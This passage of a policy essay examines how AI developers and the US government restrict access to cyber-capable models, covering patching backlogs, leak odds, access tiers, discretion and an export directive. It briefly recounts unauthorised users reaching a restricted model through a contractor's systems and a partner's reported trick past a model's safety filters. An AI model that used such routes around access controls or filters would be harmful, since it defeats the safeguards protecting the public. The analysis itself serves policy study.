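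VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, the number of findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and calls the result a staggering failure. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, compares that count with a figure of 629, which includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that neither count includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make in their own products. The public record probably understates what the programme achieved, since it covers the part that depends most on volunteers. But outsiders can measure only that part, and by VulnCheck's count the number of candidates grew by almost 12,000 between early September and early November while the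 ledger gained 15 fixes.

### Why patching became the bottleneck

After a software flaw is found, someone must reproduce it, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the problem and design a patch, which protects users only once they install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much easier, but most of the later work still depends on people. The high- and critical-severity flaws it found took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

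The backlog begins before the reports reach the maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but the dashboard lists only 1,862 as reported after such a check. Anthropic says it has not yet passed on many confirmed flaws for lack of capacity. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the outside check, in some cases at their request. This is faster, but it leaves the maintainers to sort real flaws from false alarms. KIberblick recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings and was left with one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, the curl project decided that 19 of 34 published reports in a later batch did not describe vulnerabilities.

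Organisations that pay people to repair their own code do much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already on general sale. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search and checks every finding before reporting it, says that maintainers have fixed about 80 percent of its 120 findings. These comparisons are rough, because the flaws may have been easier to fix, but they suggest that a shortage of skilled labour limits repairs more than a lack of access to the best model does.

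A released patch also protects only the people who install it. Just Security notes that organisations have long taken weeks to months to install patches, and that many schools, hospitals and utilities run old systems for which no patches exist. Lead time does little for these institutions unless someone helps them replace those systems.

Meanwhile, attackers could find the unrepaired flaws themselves, as other researchers seem to have done. The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to about 1,700 in November, which VulnCheck attributes to other people independently finding the same flaws before they were fixed.

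The premise about lead time therefore holds for large companies with security teams, but only partly for everyone else. A gatekeeper that wants to get more out of the same lead time would do better to pay for checking and patching suspected flaws than to look for more. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

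### The risk that each recipient adds

Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking access during a programme, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* recipients leaks is then 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak | Expected number of leaks | Added to the chance by one more recipient |
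|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 0.6 points |
| 200 | 87% | 2 | 0.1 points |
| 500 | 99% | 5 | under 0.01 points |

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 recipients to about 200 in June. On these invented odds, that growth made a leak very likely rather than fairly likely. To keep the overall chance of a leak below 10% with 200 recipients, the gatekeeper would have to reduce each recipient's chance of leaking to roughly 1 in 1,900.

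The last column of the table weakens the case for stopping at 200 recipients. If a single leak would defeat the restriction, the 201st recipient hardly matters, because a leak is already likely. If the damage grows with every leak, the expected number of leaks is the better measure, and each recipient adds the same amount to it. A gatekeeper that refuses applicants because of the risk of leaks should therefore explain which kind of damage it expects.

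The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but recipients use the same cloud companies, contractors and login software, and they all depend on the gatekeeper's own systems. A weakness in any of these can expose many recipients at once, and shortening the list of recipients does not remove it. If each recipient still has a 1% chance of leaking, shared weaknesses make it less likely that any leak occurs but more likely that several occur together. Some recipients are also more careless than others, and a few may account for most of the risk. Finally, the calculation treats all leaks alike, although a stolen login is easier to deal with than a copied exploit.

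On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the programme, a small group that met in a private channel on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors, not through a careless recipient. They guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and that the guess drew on information about the company's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had used the model continuously, though not for attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg's report appeared about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

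The group would probably have got in just as easily if Anthropic had admitted five partners instead of fifty. Each recipient does add risk, but the length of the list may matter less than how well the gatekeeper secures its own suppliers and how quickly it detects unauthorised users. Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools. No plausible level of care would prevent every leak among so many, so a short list can only be temporary.

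### Rules and judgement

Anthropic's quick change of view on safeguards supports the claim that written rules cannot keep up. A week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic knew of no safeguards that were good enough. A law passed in May to ban the release of Mythos-class models would have been out of date almost immediately, and so would a law that required the filters in use at the time.

But some written rules work well in the same field. By convention, researchers publish a software flaw 90 days after they discover it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws that Mythos Preview finds. The convention can cover flaws its designers could not have foreseen because it sets a deadline and leaves the technical details to others. A rule for selective access could work similarly, with a default end date and a duty to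 give reasons for extending it. Fast change is a reason to let someone judge how dangerous a model is and whether its filters work, but it does not show that the same people should be free to decide how long their judgement stands or to choose recipients without stated criteria.

### Rivals and open weights

The main objection to restriction is that it achieves little, because others soon have the same capability. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

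Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Measures of general ability give similar or shorter gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can handle. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models.

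The Kimi models also show how quickly hacking ability can change. In July the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish with open weights, and found it well behind the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, letting an attacker run any code they like, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would have been harder to break into.

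Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro three months later and released its weights in November. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the new model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for K3. Moonshot had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from its training, and a version trained with that material scored 90.5%. The company said it did not want to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This had a limited effect on what attackers can download, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on the same test.

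These scores come from a different test from the ones the two institutes used in July, so they do not show that K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos Preview. Moonshot says the model remains behind the best closed models. But the scores make it hard to assume in December that attackers have nothing comparable to what Anthropic restricted in April.

### Resilience instead of restriction

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, published on 29 June 2026 by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that if an open equivalent of Mythos is coming within a year, time and money spent on keeping people away from the model cannot go to the work that will protect them once it arrives. The essay recommends that governments and developers speed up patching, put more resources into it, and monitor networks for suspicious behaviour, which can reveal an attack even when nobody knows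 the flaw behind it. It notes that the US administration was proposing to cut $700 million from its cybersecurity agency's budget while tightening control over models. The essay also warns that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and it favours open models partly because more people can inspect them and find problems.

The record of patching supports much of this argument. If maintainers can fix only one in eight of the flaws they hear about, another month of exclusive access helps less than adding people to write and install patches. But restriction and resilience may not compete for the same resources. Project Glasswing came with $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and the administration could have restricted the models without proposing to cut the agency's budget. Some of the work the Stimson Center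 recommends also takes time, which a restriction can provide.

The best reply to the objection is that even a short lead has value, because flaws patched during it stay patched after it ends. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and attackers cannot use them against people who have installed the update, whichever model the attackers later download. A serious flaw takes an average of two weeks to patch, and users take a few weeks to months to install the patch, so a lead of four to seven months is long enough to find many flaws and protect users from them. The Stimson Center, which mostly objects to restriction as a long-term policy, concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

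But the lead becomes less valuable over time. Flaws found in the first weeks are the most likely to be repaired before attackers catch up, while those found near the end may only add to the backlog. Defenders outside the programme also lose more with every month they wait, because attackers get closer to having the capability and these defenders do not.

### How long a restriction can be necessary

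For a cyber capability like Mythos Preview's, the 2026 figures support a restriction of several months. The British institute's gap of 4 to 7 months, counted from 7 April, would put an open equivalent between early August and early November. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that early August was too soon. Refusing a hospital access protects nobody once attackers can download an equivalent, so by November, when K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash were available to anyone, a gatekeeper needed fresh evidence to keep withholding this level of capability from honest defenders, such as a test of the best open models alongside Mythos Preview.

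Each stronger model starts a new period of restricted access, and Anthropic expects to face the same problem again as capabilities improve in other fields. If every new model is restricted for six months, each restriction may be short and reasonable, yet the same recipients could stay ahead of everyone else for years. An end date should therefore apply to a level of capability, so that access to that level opens on time even if the gatekeeper is restricting something newer. This does not prevent a permanent inner circle with early access to the strongest models, because that depends on who gets into each new round.

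One argument for restriction puts the burden of proof on those who want wider access, because a mistaken release can be irreversible, while a mistaken restriction can end the next day. This is a good argument about open weights, and anyone who publishes them should have to show beforehand that the danger is acceptable. It is weaker for access through the developer's servers, which the gatekeeper can still tighten or end. Delay can also cause irreversible harm if a utility suffers an attack that it could have prevented with the model.

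For hosted access, the gatekeeper should therefore bear the burden of justifying the restriction. It has the test results, knows how many flaws its recipients have fixed, and may profit from keeping the model scarce. A refused applicant, without this information, can hardly prove that the restriction is no longer useful. In the first weeks after an unexpected jump in capability, a gatekeeper can reasonably ask for some trust while it gathers evidence. After that, it should justify each extension with published comparisons to the models attackers can already get and figures for completed repairs. A count of candidate flaws is not enough, because it can keep rising while few people become safer.

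## How much discretion the companies keep

A company has discretion over access when it can decide a case in more than one way without breaking a rule that binds it. Anthropic published almost no rules for choosing recipients in April 2026 but had a detailed set by October. OpenAI promised in April to avoid arbitrary choices. Both companies still have a good deal of discretion, though not always at the same points.

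### Confining, structuring and checking

The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), a book about officials such as police officers, prosecutors and immigration officers. He defined officials as having discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them a choice between courses of action, including doing nothing. Davis wanted to eliminate unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means limiting what an official may decide. Structuring it means guiding the choice within those limits, mainly by publishing the criteria and the reasons for decisions. Checking it means having someone else review the result. For example, a law might confine a visa officer's discretion to short visits, published criteria might structure it, and a superior might check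 it by hearing appeals.

Davis wanted the best amount of control for each power in its particular circumstances, not the most control possible. Reiss (1970), in a review of *Discretionary Justice*, objected that Davis never explained how to find that amount and gave no evidence that his advice would lead to more justice. Reiss suspected that openness protects people better than rules or review do, but is also the easiest of the three for officials to subvert, for instance by settling a matter in private before the public hearing.

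Remington's review of the book was more enthusiastic. It explained that, under Davis's approach, a public agency should give reasons, treat people consistently, let them challenge a decision before someone who can change it, and tell them what they could do to get a different result. The last requirement suits access schemes well, because an applicant refused over a missing document can easily supply it once told it is missing.

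Davis's terms also apply to a company that screens applicants, because it must turn general aims into decisions about particular cases, even though it can claim more freedom than a visa office. Reiss asked why anyone should view law schools' admission and appeal procedures differently from those of a state employment service.

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished weak from strong discretion. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol has weak discretion, because applying that standard takes judgement. A sergeant who may take any five has strong discretion, because no standard binds the choice. Dworkin also used "weak discretion" in a second sense, for an official whose decision nobody can reverse, however clear the standard is. A refused applicant can argue that a gatekeeper with a standard to apply did so wrongly,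 whereas an applicant refused by a gatekeeper with strong discretion can still call the choice foolish or unfair but cannot point to a standard that the gatekeeper failed to follow.

### Project Glasswing: selection without published criteria

In April Anthropic published no criteria for choosing the roughly 50 recipients of Mythos Preview from the many organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered no general way to apply, although open-source maintainers could ask for access through the existing Claude for Open Source programme. This was close to strong discretion. Because there was no standard to meet, a software company that Anthropic left out could not show that it qualified.

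Writing criteria and reviewing applications would have used up some of the lead time, which is a reasonable defence for having no application route in the first weeks. But Anthropic took six months to open one for Mythos models.

Anthropic explained the June expansion more fully. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Later rounds would prioritize providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that each new partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

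These statements gave the selection less structure than they might seem to. The figure of 100 million described most of the partners Anthropic had chosen but was not a threshold for admission, so Anthropic could reject a company whose failure would affect 150 million people and admit one whose failure would affect 10 million. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 newcomers, so outsiders could not check whether it had treated similar organisations alike. Secrecy helps protect recipients from people trying to steal their logins, but Anthropic had named eleven partners in April.

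Throughout this period, security teams could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, less sensitive models that were already on general sale. Mythos had no such procedure, so access depended on Anthropic's choice and, in many cases, on lobbying. Axios reported on 9 June that the company was working on a formal programme for Mythos 5 but had given no timeline. In August, Anthropic said it was still expanding Project Glasswing, now in collaboration with the US government.

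### The three tiers of October

On 6 October, Anthropic added the Mythos models to the Cyber Verification Program and divided the program into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Every tier includes Mythos, so the tiers differ mainly in what the safeguards let recipients do. Much of the work in the upper tiers is penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team is a group that plays the attacker in such exercises.

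| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
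| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and attest to basic protections for their accounts. Red Team Access requires stricter protections, including background checks on staff. It also requires evidence that depends on the kind of applicant. A company's in-house red team, for instance, must document the company's security programme, perhaps with a recognised certificate or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least 12 months. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test systems of this importance, and explain which necessary activities the Red Team tier would not allow.

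This is a large improvement on April, because a security team can now see what to prepare. But most of the precise rules bind applicants and recipients, not Anthropic. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit, whereas Anthropic faces no consequence for missing its two-week target. Anthropic says that Red Team reviews are currently taking longer because of high demand, and tells applicants that they need not contact support about a delay. It makes few firm promises, but one is to give applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application.

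The earlier choices also carry over into the new system, because Anthropic is moving the existing members of Project Glasswing into Specialized Access. Its notice of the change does not mention a new application. Newcomers to that tier face an in-depth review involving the US government, and operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. The organisations that Anthropic selected without published criteria do not seem to need to pass such a review, though some of them may well be able to.

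### Refusal and withdrawal

Anthropic emails applicants a decision or a request for more information. It does not promise to give reasons for a refusal, and its rules describe no appeal. A refused applicant can keep using the public models and any tier it has obtained, and may apply again after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence.

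The seven-day wait is short, and reapplying works well for a firm that forgot a certificate or used the wrong account. It helps less if the firm thinks Anthropic misread the certificate, because the firm can only send the same evidence to the same company, possibly without knowing what went wrong. Davis's third control, checking, is therefore largely missing. Anthropic may have a senior employee review difficult cases, but applicants have no right to ask for this.

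Anthropic also says that it may review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion if we see activity that violates our policies", which ties the power to a violation. It has weak discretion in deciding whether a recipient has violated a policy, since there is a standard to apply. Its discretion in choosing the consequence is much closer to strong, because the programme's rules do not specify which violations lead to a narrower tier and which to removal.

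The rules also do not provide for a warning or hearing before Anthropic acts. Requiring one in every case would be unwise, since a recipient who is attacking a hospital should lose access immediately. A hearing afterwards would not delay the cutoff. Without one, a security team whose authorised test looked like a real attack depends on Anthropic's willingness to reconsider.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

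OpenAI started its programme, now called Daybreak, on 5 February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it promised in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use" by using clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and by automating decisions over time. The company thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far more than Anthropic had admitted. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Two days after making the promise, OpenAI presented the first participating organisations in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*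 (2026).

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking patches. Red covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and gives organisations access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval within Red. OpenAI also decides what an approval changes for each model. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, for instance, but not on its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, so recipients must choose between the newer, more capable general models and fewer refusals.

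OpenAI says it evaluates requests on factors such as identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. Judging that last factor is more subjective than checking a passport, and it could favour a large security company over a small hospital that only wants to protect itself. OpenAI does not say how it weighs these factors against one another, but it does say that a purchase or contract cannot guarantee access.

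Individuals must meet fixed requirements before OpenAI will check their identity. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, turn on stronger account security and own an approved physical security key. Even then, approval is not automatic. Organisations fill in a form and go through a business check run by Persona, a verification company. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the company then carries out internal "eligibility and suitability checks", but it does not explain what makes an organisation suitable.

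Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, but OpenAI notes that some may have access to it anyway. It does not give grounds for these exceptions or provide a way to request one, so an independent researcher could not request access even if they were as skilled as someone who had received it.

An individual who fails verification can try again only if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI says that its support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. In an undated thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing Persona's identity check and then being refused several times. The researcher had got into Anthropic's programme without difficulty, and a colleague on the same team had got into OpenAI's. A support employee replied that verification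 "does not support retries or appeals", but later moved the matter to a support ticket. The researcher suspected a software bug but had no way to find out why access was refused. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the refusal.

OpenAI acknowledges that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the people affected to apply again under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back. It does better when recipients lose access because their security settings or plan no longer qualify. It tells them which requirement they failed, and they can correct the problem before reapplying.

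Automation partly serves OpenAI's aim of avoiding arbitrary selection, since a support employee who cannot override a result cannot do a favour for a friend or an important customer. But for an applicant, a secret rule that nobody can correct may be no better than an employee's whim. The discretion has moved from the people who handle cases to the people who design the checks, with whom applicants have no contact. Openness and review would matter more here, because one design mistake can affect every applicant in the same position.

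Neither Anthropic's tiers nor OpenAI's Daybreak helps a vaccine researcher whose questions trigger a biology filter. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay in place in every tier. OpenAI has a separate trusted-access programme called Rosalind Biodefense, according to a headline on the aggregator Feedbagel.

### A small firm applies for Red Team Access

The example here is an invented penetration-testing firm with four testers and three years in business. Anthropic accepts any one of several proofs from an established testing firm: authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams; a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw; or an accreditation such as CREST. The firm has none of these, so it applies under the rules for smaller firms. The table traces its application through Anthropic's published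 rules, on the assumption that a reviewer decides wherever no rule settles the outcome.

| Point in the process | What the rules provide | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The firm needs an enterprise or developer account, and an owner or administrator must apply | Rule |
| Identity | The firm supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying shows photo identification | Rule |
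| Security | The firm attests to six protections, including background checks and company-controlled devices | Rule |
| Age and staff | The firm has existed for at least a year and has at least two testers with certificates in offensive security | Rule |
| Track record | The firm provides public information about its services, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months | Rule on what to send; person on whether it is convincing |
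| Planned use | The firm describes its team's work and how it will use the model | Person |
| Access during the review | The firm receives Defense Access if it qualifies | Rule |
| Red Team decision | Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval | Person |
| Timing | Anthropic aims for two weeks but sets no deadline | Person |
| Work for clients | The firm needs a separate approval for its testing service | Person |
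| After a refusal | The firm may apply again after seven days | Rule on when; person on the result |

The published rules help the firm even before it applies. It has to meet four requirements, while an accredited competitor has to meet only one, but it can see that a single recent CVE credit in its own name would put it in the easier category. If it is likely to find a suitable flaw, earning that credit may be less trouble than collecting certificates and client references. In April the firm had nothing comparable to work towards.

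The separate approval for client work could matter more to the firm than the Red Team decision itself. By default, approval covers only security work on an organisation's own systems and some independent research, but this firm makes its living by testing other organisations' systems. It can register its service for approval only after being accepted into a tier, and it must explain who operates the model and what clients receive. Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week, so even if it meets its targets for both decisions, the firm waits about three weeks before it can use the model for client work. If the firm starts earlier, it breaks the programme's terms and can lose access.

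A rule of OpenAI's Daybreak programme would probably exclude the firm before anyone considered its qualifications. Daybreak lets recipients test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation. But OpenAI limits the programme to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", which seems to cover most of what the firm does. OpenAI refers organisations with such needs to a separate partner programme.

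Anthropic's most important remaining discretion is its power to refuse a firm that meets every listed requirement. A criminal group could buy a three-year-old company, hire two certified testers and forge a convincing report, and a reviewer who notices something odd should be able to say no. Davis's best amount of discretion would therefore not be zero here. But as written, the power also lets Anthropic refuse a firm because reviewers were busy, because it preferred better-known names, or for no particular reason, and the firm could not show that Anthropic had broken a rule. Anthropic could confine the power by listing the kinds of grounds on which it refuses qualified applicants, in phrases such as "doubts about who owns the company" that would tell a forger very little.

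The reviewers may work from internal guidance that already contains such a list. This would limit each reviewer's discretion and make decisions more consistent. It would limit Anthropic much less, because the company can rewrite the guidance whenever it likes and applicants cannot cite a document they have never seen.

Both companies can also change the published rules, including for people they have already admitted. OpenAI required existing individual users to have a physical security key by 1 October or lose access. Anthropic will require stronger login protection for Defense Access from 15 December. Both changes are sensible, and the companies gave recipients notice. But the American rulemaking that Davis admired normally requires an agency to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments before adopting it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to do this when they change the terms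 of access.

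## When the government picks the trusted partners

A government might have an authority to choose the recipients that a company lacks, because voters can replace a president and courts can strike down an agency's decision. Nobody elected the people at Anthropic and OpenAI who decide on access, and outsiders cannot easily remove them. Since June 2026 the US government has taken part in choosing the recipients, but it has told the public very little about how.

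### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, 60 days to create a secret test for models and a voluntary framework for their developers.

The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and its results determine how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. The benchmarking process is classified. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a developer learns about how its own model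 did.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then select those partners together. The stated purpose of this early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

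Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although press reports often described them as a review before public release. The order therefore limits the government's head start, but nothing limits how long the partners may have the model before anyone else does. A developer and the government could agree never to release it more widely.

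The order never defines a trusted partner. Apart from the stated purpose, the closest thing to a criterion is section 2, which directs CISA to help State and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools. These include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The mention of small organisations matters because they gain least from a scheme that favours large software suppliers. But section 2 does not make them trusted partners, and a rural hospital could not sue to enforce it, because section 5 includes the routine clause that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

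Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks secured a voluntary scheme and the 30-day limit while others pushed for a mandatory one. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, however, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

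### The June directive

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received the letter that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the government's records.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order could apply to people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home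 country.

The central legal issue is whether a model "releases" its technology when it answers a user's question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does. A user never sees the model's weights or source code, Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce would probably answer that users can extract some of the model's abilities by training a new model on its replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of this. But programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from the compiled programs that companies sell, and the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs.

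The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although the letter itself applied to citizens of every foreign country. The Harvard essay concludes that the legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein considers it at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

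The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable 5's filters that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said the trick was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of code and repair it. According to the company, the trick had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

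Whichever account is closer to the truth, the models went offline before anyone independent of the two parties had examined the evidence. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it argued that this power belonged in a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Protect Democracy notes in its complaint that the government published neither the partners' names nor its reasons for choosing them. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on two Anthropic products in a letter that relied on commitments from the company, Cybersecurity News (2026) reported. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose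 malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

### GPT-5.6 and the green light

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. Instead, on 26 June, two weeks after the directive, it began with a preview for about 20 partners. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and had told officials about the partners' participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes these statements and treats the July report as the point when government approval of public releases became a regular practice.

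OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any publicly known order or rule, but it had just seen what happened when Anthropic turned down a request. The think tank is certain that OpenAI took note, which is a fairly safe inference about the company's motives.

Judging by the government's own records, AI companies apparently propose trusted partners and the government approves them. In the autumn, the government listed 28 communications to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before its release. It said the names were derived from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. If the selection works this way, a hospital that is not already a customer of a leading AI company, or that the company leaves off its list, may never come to an official's attention.

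The earliest of these messages predates the final framework by more than a month, so officials were approving recipients before they had finished the rules for doing so.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, but would not say what it contained. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

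Most of what the public knows comes from sources briefed on meetings at the White House the next day. They told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that a covered model is closed, meaning its developer does not publish the weights, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the government's 30 days, the developer's employees have limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, so a developer or an applicant has no single office to complain to. The sources did not know who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify.

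Open-weight models are exempt, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the companies they were considering extending the framework to cover these models. The exemption leaves a large gap in protection and means that the framework puts the most pressure on the developers who have kept the most control over their models.

Even the companies in the room had trouble keeping track of the rules, because the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final document and they were working largely from memory, according to an Axios *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Developers outside the room knew less, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that they might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the smaller laboratories were unhappy with the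 arrangement. By 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models it covers and who has access to the document.

### The lawsuit over the records

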